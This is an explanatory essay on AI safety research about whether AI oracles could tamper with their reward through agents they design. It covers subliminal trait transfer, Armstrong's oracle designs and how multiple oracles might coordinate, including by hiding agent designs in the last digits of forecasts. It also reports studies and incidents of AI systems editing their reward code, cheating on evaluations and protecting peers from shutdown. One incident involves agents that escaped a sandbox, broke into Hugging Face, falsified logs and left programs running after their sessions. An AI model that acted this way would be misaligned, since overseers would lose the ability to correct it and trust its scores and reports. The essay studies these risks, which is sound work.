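In 2025, Alex Cloud and colleagues reported that a language model can pass on a trait through data unrelated to that trait, which they called subliminal learning. van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026), in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, repeated and extended part of this work. They told a "teacher" model that it loved a certain animal, such as pandas, and had it continue sequences of random numbers. They removed any output that wasn't a properly formatted list of numbers. Then they trained a "student", initially the same model without the instruction, on 10,000 of the teacher's completions. They trained a control student on numbers from a model without a favourite animal. Afterwards, they asked both students about their favourite animal.

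The students tended to pick up the teacher's preference. Preferences for politicians transferred more strongly than preferences for animals. A control student based on Qwen named Donald Trump in about 0.06% of its answers, while a student whose teacher admired him did so in about 78%. Van der Weijden and colleagues also tried chess moves instead of numbers, which usually had a weaker effect.

However, the results varied a great deal by model and by preference. A Gemma student showed a smaller effect than a Qwen student, and a Ministral student showed almost none. Qwen students became *less* likely to name elephants, dogs or tigers after training on numbers from teachers that preferred those animals. In the animal experiments, the share of Qwen's answers that named a single animal as requested also fell from about 99% to about 50%, a side effect that someone might notice.

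A reviewer who reads the data is unlikely to find the trait. In the panda experiment, a simple classifier could hardly distinguish the teacher's numbers from the control numbers. *You Didn't Have to Say it Like that* (2026) found that traits also pass through faithful paraphrases of ordinary text, even text that contradicts the preference being passed on. *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026) found that students picked up their teachers' value preferences from answers to routine tasks with no explicit opinion questions. How much they picked up varied with the teacher's training, the task and the student.

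The relationship between the two models is easier to check. Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Defence against the dark arts of distillation*, say a student can inherit its teacher's traits when it shares the teacher's base parameters. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) likewise found that misalignment transferred most strongly when the training data came from a model of the teacher's own family. So a reviewer could ask whether the research agent starts from the same base model as the oracle. Egan and colleagues also developed a way to recover an unknown trait from how training changes the student's parameters. It compares several datasets from one teacher, since the trait shows up in all of them while other content varies. They tested it on animal preferences and could suppress these with almost no loss of performance.

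In most of these experiments, researchers gave the teacher its trait and arranged for the student to learn from it, but the teacher didn't have to intend the transfer. An oracle that writes training data for an agent built on its own base model might therefore pass on some of its dispositions without planning to. However, a fondness for pandas is very different from a plan to edit a database, and nobody in these studies tried to transfer loyalty to the teacher.

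### Whose reward is "my reward"?

An oracle that tries to pass on its own goal faces a further obstacle, because the goal may change its meaning in the copy. A student that inherits "I like pandas" likes the same animals as its teacher, but one that inherits "I want my reward to be high" wants a high reward for *itself*. Even an exact copy of a reward-maximising oracle would therefore secure its own reward first, and it would be loyal only if it counted the oracle as part of "me".

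In *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models*, Hao and Ho (2026) trained five language models to have a definite idea of what "I" refers to. They used 1,200 short dialogues for each of five ideas: the model is its file of parameters, its current running process, its whole family of models, its objective, or its preferences. They removed anything from the dialogues that expressed a wish or an intention. In one test, they told each model that it had developed a more capable successor under an operator's instruction and would soon be retired, with a backup kept. The model could train the successor as its own continuation, as an individual that puts the model's instructions above the operator's, or as one that follows the operator.

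| What "I" refers to | Continuation | Obeys the model first | Follows the operator |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training (base models) | 4% | 0% | 96% |
| Parameters | 11% | 4% | 85% |
| Running process | 10% | 4% | 86% |
| Model family | 48% | 8% | 43% |
| Objective | 44% | 10% | 46% |
| Preferences | 43% | 17% | 41% |

Models that identified with something a successor could share were much more likely to make the successor their continuation. This is one way an oracle might design a successor for its own benefit without valuing reward. Of the options, a successor that obeys the oracle first would most help an oracle that seeks reward, but models chose it fairly rarely, whatever they identified with. It would also be of limited use to an oracle that can't send instructions.

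These results concern what a model wants for its successor, but how a successor treats the model that designed it matters at least as much for indirect reward tampering. A shared identity could work against the oracle. Hao and Ho asked models to approve their own shutdown if an identical deployment took over their work. The base models agreed 47% of the time, while those that identified with parameters, family, objective or preferences agreed 74% to 95% of the time. The latter seemed to regard any single copy as dispensable. A successor that saw itself and the oracle as the same entity might not much mind if staff retired the oracle over a bad score.

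These results come from multiple-choice answers to imaginary situations, given by models that the researchers trained once per idea. No model had the means to build or change a successor. The untrained models chose the operator almost every time, so the results give no reason to expect this behaviour from a model that hasn't learned such an idea of itself.

### Models that favour or protect other models

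A successor might also help the oracle without being designed to be loyal, if AI models tend to favour one another. The evidence that they favour their own kind of output is mixed. In a comparison of medical answers, *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) found that every model tested as a judge ranked its own answer higher than outside judges did. Hiding the models' names removed only about 8% of this bias. By contrast, *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) analysed data from an earlier study of "AI-AI bias" and found no detectable extra preference for a model's own text. If the bias is real, a research agent built on the oracle's base model might describe its own design too favourably when the panel asks for its opinion. This would raise the oracle's score slightly, and staff could avoid it by asking someone else.

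*Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* found much stronger behaviour. Researchers gave a model an ordinary task, such as grading a second model's work or managing files on a server, that would lead to the second model's shutdown if done faithfully. They never asked the first model to prevent this. It learned only from documents that the second model existed and how the two had worked together. All eight models tested sometimes protected the second model, for example by disabling the shutdown mechanism or copying its parameters to another server, and some raised its marks. They did this more for a peer that had been cooperative, but also for one that hadn't.

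Kahn (2026) reports in *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* that Gemini 3 Flash disabled a friendly peer's shutdown mechanism in 99.7% of trials. Claude Haiku 4.5 mostly objected openly, refusing the task and arguing that its peer deserved an appeal. Dawn Song, who led the research, told Kahn that her team doesn't know why the models behave like this. The models may be playing a role, repeating patterns from their training text, applying too broadly what they learned about avoiding harm, or acting on a real motive to preserve other models.

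Google DeepMind researchers found that earlier cases of models scheming to save *themselves* came largely from prompts that stressed how important the model's goal was, and almost disappeared without that emphasis. Song said her team's prompts contained no such language. But the company in her team's main experiments was fictional, and the team had arranged for the peer's survival to depend on the model's task.

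This experiment comes closest to what the oracle needs, because one AI model falsified another's score without being told to. It suggests that a research agent might protect the oracle if the agent learned that a low rating would lead to the oracle's retirement and could influence that rating. But the models in the study raised their peers' scores to keep them above the threshold for shutdown. If the laboratory retires oracles that score below 4, an agent with this motive has a reason to raise a 3 to a 4, but not a 5 to a 10.

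## Could oracles reward one another through an agent they design?

An oracle has no reason to design a tampering successor if nothing that happens after people read its answer can raise its reward, and no way to design one if it can only pick from a few harmless answers. In *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) based the counterfactual oracle and the low-bandwidth oracle, respectively, on these two ideas. They made the worst-case assumption that at least one possible answer would free the oracle and earn it the maximum reward, and that an unrestricted oracle would choose that answer. In November 2019, Armstrong pointed out that both designs could fail if there is more than one oracle.

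### Two designs that restrain a lone oracle

A counterfactual oracle earns reward only on the rare occasions when nobody reads its answer. Each time someone asks a question, a random draw decides whether to hide the answer. Usually it stays visible. The oracle then shuts down with a reward of 0, and only afterwards do people see what it wrote. With a small probability there is an erasure instead, which means that no person ever sees the answer. An automated system waits for the outcome and scores the answer against it. The reward is

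$$R = I_E \, S(F, o),$$

where $I_E$ is 1 in an erasure and 0 otherwise, $F$ is the quantity people asked about, and $o$ is the answer. $S$ is a proper scoring rule, such as $-(F-o)^2$, whose expected value is highest when the oracle reports its real expectation. The oracle therefore does best to report $\mathbb{E}(F \mid E)$, the value it expects if nobody reads the answer.

People build successors only from answers they have read, and the oracle's reward for those answers is 0, so a lone counterfactual oracle gains nothing by describing a tampering agent. Everitt and colleagues show this with a causal diagram that includes two versions of the world, one where people read the answer and one where it is hidden. The reward depends only on the version where the answer is hidden, which the answer does not influence.

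This protection reduces accuracy. Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small neural network to forecast the profits of 26 fictional companies. When investors saw a forecast, the profit became 70% of what it would otherwise have been plus 60% of the forecast, so a company due to make 6 would make 7.8 if the network forecast 6. The network's error fell to zero in erasures but not when investors saw the forecasts, because it was predicting what profits would be if investors didn't see them. Heitzig (2026) objects in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory* that this is the wrong case to predict, since anyone who asks a question knows that they will read the answer.

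A request for a design also fits the scheme badly, because someone has to run a design to find out how good it is. If the automated system did so during an erasure, the successor would be active while the reward was still undecided. The electrolyte laboratory could instead ask the oracle to predict which research agent the laboratory's own engineers would design in six months without help. In an erasure, the engineers would design the agent, and a program would compare their design with the hidden prediction. This application extends the scheme, but *Contest*, a 2019 post in which Armstrong offered $1,000 for good questions to ask such oracles, attracted similar ideas. One entrant suggested asking for the message that the user would want to send back from a week in the future.

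People always read a low-bandwidth oracle's answer, and its reward depends on what happens next. Its protection is that it must choose from a list $L$ of answers that people already consider safe. If $L$ is a list of companies and the question is whose shares will do best next week, the reward for naming company $o$ could be

$$R(o) = \frac{|L| - r(o)}{|L| - 1},$$

where $r(o)$ is the company's eventual rank. Naming the best performer earns 1 and naming the worst earns 0.

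The laboratory's engineers could design 32 research agents and let such an oracle choose one. The laboratory would build the chosen agent and another picked at random, then reward the oracle for how much better the chosen one did. Armstrong and O'Rourke suggest this method for research projects. An oracle that can only give a number from 1 to 32 can't describe a new agent. But it still has an incentive to tamper, and if one of the 32 agents inflated its own results, the oracle would have a reason to choose it.

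### Two oracles and two designs

Suppose two laboratories each run a counterfactual oracle and make their random draws independently. In Armstrong's argument, each oracle's answer contains the design of an agent that would give the *other* oracle maximal reward. The design could be placed in the least significant part of the answer, such as the last decimal places of a forecast, where it would reduce accuracy only slightly. With an erasure probability of 1%, the possible outcomes are as follows.

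| What happens to the answers | Probability | Which design people can build | Which oracle can gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| People read both | 98.01% | Both | Neither, as both rewards are already 0 |
| Only the first is erased | 0.99% | The second oracle's | The first |
| Only the second is erased | 0.99% | The first oracle's | The second |
| Both are erased | 0.01% | Neither | Neither, beyond its ordinary score |

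When only the first oracle's answer is erased, staff at the second laboratory read their oracle's answer and build the agent it describes. That agent then takes over the system scoring the first oracle, or changes the world to make the first oracle's answer correct. The second oracle gets no reward for this, and benefits only if its own answer is erased while people read the first oracle's answer. Most of the damage would earn the oracles nothing, because 98% of the time people read both answers and could build both agents.

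The invented numbers from the break-even model can be reused here. An erased answer earns $h = 0.7$ if it is honest and $g = 0.69$ if it includes a design for the other oracle and no agent intervenes. An agent described in an answer people read succeeds with probability $p = 0.06$, and the erasure probability is $\varepsilon = 0.01$. If both oracles include designs, each can expect, when its own answer is erased,

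$$g + (1-\varepsilon)\,p\,(1-g) \approx 0.708.$$

This is more than the 0.700 each would get if both were honest. If only one oracle includes a design, the honest one gets about 0.718, the best result of all, and the other gets 0.69.

An oracle would struggle to make its plan likely to succeed without making its prediction much less accurate. It could encode an agent's design in the last decimal places of a numerical answer with almost no loss of accuracy, but people don't normally look there for designs to build. If the oracle is asked to predict a design that engineers would produce, staff intend to build the answer, but any feature the engineers would not have included makes the prediction less accurate.

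### What the oracles would have to believe about each other

These rewards form a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by not cooperating, whatever the other does, but both would do better if both cooperated. An oracle that uses causal decision theory considers only what its own answer causes. Because its answer does not affect whether the other oracle includes a design, including one would only lower its own expected reward by about 0.01, so it stays honest.

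Superrational choice rests on the expectation that similar reasoners choose alike. An oracle that expects the other to reason exactly as it does compares only the outcomes in which their choices match, 0.708 and 0.700, and includes the design. Functional decision theory, a formal theory that Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares defend, recommends choices of this kind. Philosophers dispute it. *On Functional Decision Theory* rejects the theory, starting from the standard view that in some situations it would be better to be irrational. An oracle could be dangerous whether or not the theory is right, because safety depends on how the oracle actually reasons.

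Training might not determine whether an oracle is causal or superrational. In *Underspecification of Oracle AI*, Rubi and Johannes consider oracles trained on past data, where no prediction affected the outcome. A clever superrational oracle would behave just like a causal one on such data. Rubi and Johannes hope that training produces causal oracles by default, but know of no way to ensure it. Both of Armstrong's designs also assume that an oracle cares only about its reward in the current episode, and Rubi and Johannes warn that superrational reasoning can undo this restriction. A superrational oracle might accept a worse result on one question as part of a policy under which other instances help it in turn.

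### Why this is not true acausal trade

The LessWrong entry *acausal trade* defines acausal trade as two agents each benefiting by predicting what the other wants and doing it, even if they can't communicate or affect each other. Armstrong says the oracles' arrangement is not true acausal trade, because the agent they create will most likely be able to see what each oracle did. *“Fully” acausal trade* (Armstrong, 2019) compares a prisoner's dilemma against a copy of yourself in the next room with one against a copy in the next universe. Only the copies in neighbouring rooms will interact after they have decided.

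Armstrong had already proposed a way to break acausal trade that works when the agents are in different universes, but not when they are merely in different rooms. *Acausal trade barriers* explains it with one agent that wants paperclips and another that wants staples. Each can make ten of what the other wants or one of what it wants itself, and if they reason identically, each makes ten for the other. Armstrong's method subtracts from each agent's utility the amount it would expect if it had never been switched on. The distant partner can't tell whether the agent was switched on and makes the ten items regardless, so cooperation is worth $10 - 10 = 0$. The trade collapses because making one item for itself is worth more to the agent, $1 - 0 = 1$.

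A successor that can look up what the oracles did could withhold the reward from an oracle that was never switched on. The amount to subtract would then be 0, and cooperation would still be worth 10.

The successor could also refuse to pay an oracle that stayed honest. Erasure hides an answer from people, but the automated system has to keep a copy to score it, and an agent that seizes the system can read the copy. In the numerical example, an honest oracle whose partner includes a design would now get 0.700 instead of 0.718, which is less than the 0.708 for including one. Even a causal oracle would then include a design if it considered the other likely enough to do the same. Writing $q$ for that probability, the condition is

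$$q\,(1-\varepsilon)\,p\,(1-g) > h-g,$$

which here requires $q$ to be above 54%.

Armstrong describes an extreme case in which one oracle uses functional decision theory and commits itself to including a design. A causal oracle that can read the first one's code sees the commitment and goes along with it. A laboratory that restricts its own oracle to causal reasoning is therefore not safe if other laboratories don't do the same. The counterfactual design assumed that nothing could manipulate the automated scoring system, and the other oracle's agent is exactly the sort of thing that might. (This all assumes that the agent does what its designer promised on its behalf, which neither oracle can enforce.)

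### Many short answers

Low-bandwidth oracles could cooperate by sending one design in pieces. Armstrong and O'Rourke warned of something similar in 2017. Suppose people consider any message of up to 5 bits safe, but their question has 1,024 possible answers, so the answer needs 10 bits. They might ask two oracles for 5 bits each. This is safe if they can check the first half and settle the first oracle's reward before they run the second oracle. If they can only check the complete answer, each oracle could send half of a dangerous message. Armstrong later extended this argument to many oracles that together design an agent, which takes over and gives them all maximal reward.

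If the oracles answer in turn and see one another's answers, they don't need superrationality. People read every answer, so each piece helps cause its sender's reward. The last oracle sees a design with one piece missing and gains by supplying it. The oracle before it can foresee this and supplies its own piece, and so on back to the first. Armstrong thinks that causal oracles are safe if they answer simultaneously and in isolation. Even then, an oracle that expected all the others to send their pieces would gain by sending its own, so safety depends on the oracles having no reason to expect this.

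The number of oracles needed is a more practical obstacle. A design of only 1,000 characters, at 8 bits each, would take 1,600 answers of 5 bits, and a working agent would probably need far more. All those rewards would have to be undecided at the same time, and someone would have to put the answers in the right order and build what they describe. A laboratory would have no reason to do this with 1,600 unrelated multiple-choice questions, but it would do so routinely if it had split a single design task into that many questions.

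### If an oracle only suspects that others exist

A laboratory could try to prevent cooperation by running only one oracle, or several laboratories could share one random draw, so that nobody reads one oracle's answer when another oracle's reward depends on an erased answer. One objection raised in the discussion of Armstrong's argument was that these measures fail unless the oracle is sure they are in place. An oracle that only suspects there are others could design an agent that searches for them and rewards those that would have done the same.

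In the inequality above, $q$ would then be the probability that another oracle exists and makes the matching choice. If the design lowers accuracy by 0.01, the oracle has to put $q$ at 54% or higher. If it lowers accuracy by 0.001, about 6% is enough. One commenter thought the problem might appear early, because it is worse for oracles that know less. But an oracle that knows little about the world would probably struggle to design an agent that works, which lowers $p$ and raises the threshold.

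Armstrong has pointed out that the agent must exist before the rewards are settled, as must a lone oracle's successor. With several oracles, the periods in which their rewards are undecided also have to overlap, since an agent that people build in July can't help an oracle whose reward became final in June. Another commenter asked why the oracles need an agent if a persuasive enough message could get people to reward every oracle that sends one. This might be quicker, but people would have to reward oracles for trying to manipulate them.

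The comments on *Contest* include a version with a single oracle, in which a hostile agent is going to arise during the episode anyway. The agent could reward the oracle for an erased answer containing instructions that would have brought the agent into existence sooner if people had read them. If many oracles had overlapping episodes, they could pass such instructions back step by step from decades in the future. Another commenter noted that the hostile agent would have to give something up in its own world for the sake of a world in which the erasure never happened. That seems a strong assumption, although an agent with an unusual decision theory might do it.

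### Matching answers without a bargain

Oracles might also arrive at matching designs without seeking reward from each other. One commenter imagined two oracles, one forecasting share prices and the other crop yields. Each simulates a world in which it does not exist and reports what happens there. Suppose the share-price forecasts happen to spell out the program of an agent. People build the agent, and it manipulates farming so that crop yields spell out the same program. The crop oracle simulates a world that contains only the share-price oracle, so it forecasts exactly those yields. Likewise, the share-price oracle simulates a world that contains only the crop oracle, where people build the agent from the crop forecasts and it manipulates share prices to spell out the program. Each forecast is accurate given the other. Neither oracle considered cooperating, so making them causal or limiting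 them to one episode would not help.

Rubi and Johannes give a less exotic example, in which OpenAI and DeepMind both ask counterfactual oracles about semiconductor prices. Each oracle assumes that nobody will see its own prediction but knows that people will see the other's. Armstrong and O'Rourke's fictional company can show how large the effect might be, although they did not make this calculation. A lone counterfactual oracle forecasts a profit of 6. With two oracles, and ignoring the rare double erasures, each has to forecast

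$$x = 0.7 \times 6 + 0.6x,$$

so $x = 10.5$. An oracle with no erasures at all, trying to make a forecast that remains true once published, would give the same number. The second oracle has cancelled the protection.

A forecast of 10.5 is still very different from one that spells out a hostile program. The company has only one self-consistent forecast, and two oracles that started at 6 and kept adjusting to each other would reach it. Share prices and harvests would have ordinary self-consistent forecasts as well as the sinister ones, and a simulation that starts from ordinary prices would probably end at an ordinary forecast. The commenter's example shows that a pair of hostile answers can be accurate, but doesn't explain why oracles would settle on that pair. Heitzig worries about cases with several self-consistent answers because, however a system picks one, it has discretion that it could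 learn to exploit. He proposes that the oracle report a set of probabilities determined by a rule fixed in advance. That works for probabilities and other statistics, but a laboratory can't build a research agent from a range of numbers.

### Removing an oracle's influence on the others

The commenter who described the two forecasters also suggested a remedy using logical counterfactuals. The oracle would suppose that its *algorithm* returns a blank wherever anything in the world runs or predicts it, not just that its own answer goes missing. The commenter compared this to a simulation in which every attempt to compute the millionth digit of pi gives 7, so that even the mathematics books in it contain a 7 there. In the oracle's simulation, the other oracle would then behave like a lone counterfactual oracle. The commenter argued by induction that any number of oracles would be safe.

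Another participant objected that if one oracle returns a blank, the other doesn't necessarily know this. The commenter replied that the oracle would search its simulation for every process that reproduces or tries to predict it, and delete their output, but admitted that it might be hard to specify what counts as a computation. Nobody offered a definition. The induction also seems to require every oracle to follow the rule. If another laboratory's oracle doesn't, a harmful answer from it can still appear in the simulated world.

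Armstrong built a similar step into a decision rule for counterfactual oracles. The oracle first works out what everyone else would do if it, and anything that reasons as it does, gave some default answer. It then takes their behaviour as fixed and chooses an answer based on what that answer would cause. A default answer helps nobody, so the other oracle has no reason to include a design, and the first oracle then has no reason to include one either. The rule can fail if the other oracle successfully pretends that it would include a design no matter what. The rule also works only if the oracle knows which oracle it is, and one commenter doubted that developers could guarantee this for a system trained on ordinary question answering. Armstrong warns that an agent with this rule would try to design a successor without it.

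*Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) recommends asking a model to predict a world that contains no powerful AI systems. Rubi and Johannes explain that it isn't enough for an oracle to imagine only its own absence, because it would expect people to build another oracle and ask that one. They think the oracle has to imagine a world in which oracles can't exist, but they don't know how to train it to do so, because no real question ever gets resolved in such a world. The electrolyte laboratory's question would also nearly contradict itself, since the staff would be asking which AI research agent people would design in a world without powerful AI.

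## Which steps of the chain have been observed in real AI systems?

Nobody has reported an AI system that tampered with its reward through an agent it had designed. Researchers have observed several of the steps separately, some in contrived experiments and others during companies' ordinary training and testing. The evidence is strongest for systems that interfere with their own scores, and gets weaker towards the end of the chain, where a successor would change its designer's score.

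### Interfering with one's own score

In *Sycophancy to Subterfuge*, Denison and colleagues (2024) tested whether a language model that had learned minor dishonest habits would go on to tamper with its reward. They trained the model on a series of tasks, beginning with flattery of a user's political views and later including a checklist that the model could alter to make unfinished work look complete. Then they put it in a mock environment where it could edit the code that computed its own reward, which they had never trained it to do. It edited the code in 45 of 32,768 trials, about one in 730, and in 7 of those it also changed the tests that would have exposed the edit. A comparison model, trained only to be helpful, never edited its reward code in 100,000 trials. The first model tampered with its reward function through its own actions, but only after training on tasks that the researchers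 had designed to lead up to it.

*Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid et al., 2025) describes a later experiment at Anthropic. The researchers told a model about several ways to cheat on programming tests, then trained it on coding tasks from the company's production training where they knew those cheats would work. The model learned to cheat. When the researchers asked it to help write code for detecting such cheating, it deliberately weakened the code in 12% of attempts. This resembles one step of the oracle's chain, because the model sabotaged part of a scoring system it was helping to build. But the detector was not an agent, and nobody used it to score the model that wrote it.

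Newer models also cheat without such preparation. In June 2026, METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. METR defines cheating as improving a result by exploiting bugs in the evaluation environment or using strategies that the task forbids. It detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had evaluated with the same agent software. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer.

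The estimated time horizon depends almost entirely on how METR treats these attempts.

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

METR regards none of these as a robust measurement. Leaving the attempts out removes all the data for several informative long tasks, and the highest estimate is far beyond the range in which METR trusts its tasks. Still, the first and last estimates come from the same runs and differ by a factor of more than 20. That gives a rough idea of how far a score can depart from the one its designers intended. METR adds that the prompts and the wording of the tasks can affect how often a model cheats. (OpenAI had to approve METR's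 post before publication, but METR says that it changed none of its conclusions as a result.)

Much of this behaviour is closer to gaming the scorer than to tampering with it. A model that copies an answer from a hidden file submits a correct answer to a scoring program that still works as built. A benchmark result is also not a training reward. METR's finding therefore shows that a current model will often get a better score without doing the intended work, but it doesn't show whether trained systems pursue reward for its own sake.

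### Going outside the task to reach the scorer

The electrolyte laboratory's research agent would have to leave its assigned work and interfere with the scoring. In July 2026, a large group of AI agents tried something similar on their own behalf. OpenAI was testing several models on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent must break into a program through one specified weakness and retrieve a secret string called a flag. OpenAI meant the agents to work separately and without internet access, but many of them found a way to exchange messages, got onto the internet, and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

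Two METR staff members and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days investigating at OpenAI. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reported that about 1,200 agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of the agents had joined the attack. Roughly 95% of the agents were copies of an unreleased research model, and the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol.

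Many of these agents had tasks that nobody could solve in the intended way. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), none of the company's models had ever solved 198 of the benchmark's 898 tasks, and these made up 93% of the tasks mentioned on the agents' message board. Most agents already had the correct flag because they had found out how the benchmark generated it. But they had concluded from the benchmark's published description that a scorer would review the record of their actions and reject a flag obtained in the wrong way, so they wanted a general method to deceive the scorer or tamper with it.

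Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents that attacked Hugging Face seemed mainly to want to understand how the scorer worked, more than to steal answers. Their automated analysis of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour found an interest in the scorer in 97 and an interest in solutions or records of earlier attempts in 89. When limited to one primary motive per agent, the analysis classified around 60% as interested in the scorer and roughly 30% as interested in solutions or earlier attempts. The investigators note that the two motives were often hard to separate.

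The check that the agents were trying to get around did not exist. OpenAI's own version of the scorer checked only the flag, so the agents could have received full marks by submitting it. OpenAI says the attack did not improve their scores. Hundreds of agents with internet access and several days to investigate were wrong about how they were scored. An oracle that wanted to tamper through a successor would need to understand its own scoring correctly before it answered.

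In at least 96 of the roughly 1,300 transcripts that Wijk and colleagues reviewed, the agent wrote entries that misrepresented what it had done. If a scorer had relied on such an entry, the falsification would have been input tampering. All the cases the investigators found were small tests, and in none of them had an agent falsified its record extensively to reach some further goal.

The investigation had serious limits. Wijk and colleagues could not question the research model, and OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report, although they say the text explains any important removal. There was far too much material for people to read, so the investigators relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to read the transcripts, and copies of that model had taken part in the attack. They noticed no lies in its analysis but aren't confident that they would have.

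OpenAI thinks training contributed to the behaviour. During one of the training runs behind the research model, attempts to find hidden files or evaluation code became more frequent, and the training then reinforced them. OpenAI also later measured how readily a model would compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym tasks, and found that running it with ChatGPT's usual software and instructions could reduce this by a factor of more than 100.

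None of these agents was an oracle designing a successor. They could run programs and use networks, so the tampering they attempted was direct. They enlisted agents that OpenAI had already started, and no person had to read a design, approve it or build anything. The closest thing to a successor was a new agent that had the same task as the agent that set up the message board, but a much larger budget. The earlier agent sent it a file of findings, and the new agent went on to direct work by hundreds of others. But OpenAI had created the new agent, and the file gave it information without setting its goals.

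### Taking a risk for another agent's score

The incident is better evidence of whether one agent will take a risk to improve another's score. Several of the group's projects depended on agents that were willing to fail their own tasks to obtain information for the rest. Some left behind small programs that would report to the message board when scoring began, after the agents themselves had stopped running. One report revealed the beginning of the command that started the scorer. The program sent the group information after its designer had stopped running, as a successor would, but it was only a simple program, and the agent had installed it itself.

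For the laboratory's research agent, changing the oracle's score was worthwhile when $5sw > rV$, where $w$ is the weight it gives to the oracle's reward and $V$ is what it stands to lose. The agents in the incident often wrote about helping their peers or "the collective", which suggests that $w$ was above zero. But many of them also had a very low $V$, because they believed they had already seen the flag in a way that would disqualify them. One agent with a very large budget left hesitated to end its run early, but agreed after others urged it to, reasoning that its own utility was "maybe already near zero".

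An agent with more to lose decided against tampering. It had originally proposed the reporting programs, and when its own turn came it considered a more ambitious one that would also interfere with the scoring. It estimated that this would help it in fewer than 5% of cases and might ruin its result in more than 20%, and deleted the program minutes before submitting its work. This is essentially the comparison in the break-even model.

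The agents' willingness to help may come from training. One researcher told the investigators that OpenAI had trained the agents to work with other agents in certain cases, and OpenAI believes that the unauthorised communication began as a generalisation from this. An oracle's successor might have a similar habit without the oracle having to instil it. But agents that needed help in the incident could ask for it, argue, and pressure a hesitant volunteer, and an oracle can't do any of this once it has answered.

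METR also mentions that the incidents OpenAI shared with it during the GPT-5.6 Sol evaluation include attempts to instruct another instance to conceal evidence of misalignment. That other instance already existed, as did the second system in the *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* experiments.

The incident offers very little evidence about persuading people, which an oracle would have to do to get its design built. One agent considered emailing a dataset's owner to ask for access, but first raised the idea with the other agents. One of them vetoed it as social engineering, and the first agent seems to have dropped the plan.

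### AI systems that help to build the next ones

People already build and run AI systems that other AI systems have helped to make. In September 2026, Anthropic reported that its model Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development. The figure is based on a scale from the research organisation Epoch AI, which Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* describes as running from AL0, with no AI involvement, to AL5, where AI works with no human in the loop. "Leads" means AL4, where the AI can complete most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. The share at this level was under 1% in February, and none of the measured work had reached AL5 by August.

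Anthropic itself judged the work, using internal records such as Slack messages, and has acknowledged that its own models made the ratings. In May, METR (2026) contested an earlier assessment of this kind. It reviewed the automated research part of an Anthropic risk report and concluded that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. METR thought a survey of model use provided little evidence about overall risk, partly because of its sample size and question framing.

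Even if the 26% is accurate, it measures who does the work, not who decides what the next model will be like. Claude could lead many tasks, such as repairing a data pipeline or running a batch of experiments, without influencing the next model's goals. The index also doesn't measure whether Claude's reward depends on how the next model behaves. Without that dependence, Claude would have no reward-based incentive to design a successor that tampers.

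Anthropic's figures are more useful for judging how closely people could review an AI system's designs. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human code review has become the bottleneck at Anthropic as Claude writes more code. According to The Business Times' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*, about 30,000 AI agents were doing research and engineering on the company's main internal platform at any one time in August. Automated monitoring screened every action before it was taken and blocked about one in 47,000 of more than a billion decisions, or over 21,000. Mint reports that a second system flagged roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for more automated review, and that about 50 a week reached a person.

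The laboratory's panel, by contrast, could spend days on the design of a single agent. Monitoring on Anthropic's scale might well catch a research agent editing a score database, because the edit is an action. It seems less likely to catch a training objective that looks harmless in the design but leads to the edit months later.

### Designers whose score depends on what they build

Two studies from 2026 closely resemble the laboratory's arrangement, in which a design is scored on what its product does. Both used AI agents as automated alignment researchers, which try to find better ways to train other models.

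In the April study, *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave the agents the open problem of training a strong model when the only supervision comes from a weaker one. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) connects this problem to how people could supervise models smarter than themselves. The agents proposed ideas, ran experiments and revised their methods based on the results, and they outperformed human researchers. Intelligibberish's *Anthropic Built AI to Solve Alignment. The AI Tried to Cheat* (2026), a second-hand account, reports that nine agents worked in parallel for five days, sharing findings and code, at a total cost of $18,000, and that they tried to game the evaluation in several ways.

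In this study, the agents' scores depended on how well the models trained with their methods performed. If the agents gamed the evaluation, though, they did so through their own actions. They could run experiments themselves, so they didn't need a successor to game the evaluation for them.

In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, published in August, Chen, Wen and Kirchner gave automated researchers a task even closer to shaping a successor's character. The agents had to propose training methods and data that would reduce failures such as deception and sycophancy in another model without much loss of general ability. They improved the target benchmarks for all ten kinds of failure they worked on. Anthropic reports that on deception, the automated researchers closed 85% of the gap between the original model's safety score and a perfect one, while human researchers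 closed 20%.

The automated researchers improved their methods by testing them repeatedly on benchmarks. The human researchers then tested the methods on benchmarks they had withheld and with Petri, a tool that simulates long adversarial conversations. The best methods also worked on models more than four times larger than the ones used during the search. Each method's score therefore depended on the new model's behavior, but it served as feedback on the idea, not as a reward for training the automated researcher. The new model was only being tested and was not working as an agent with access to a score record.

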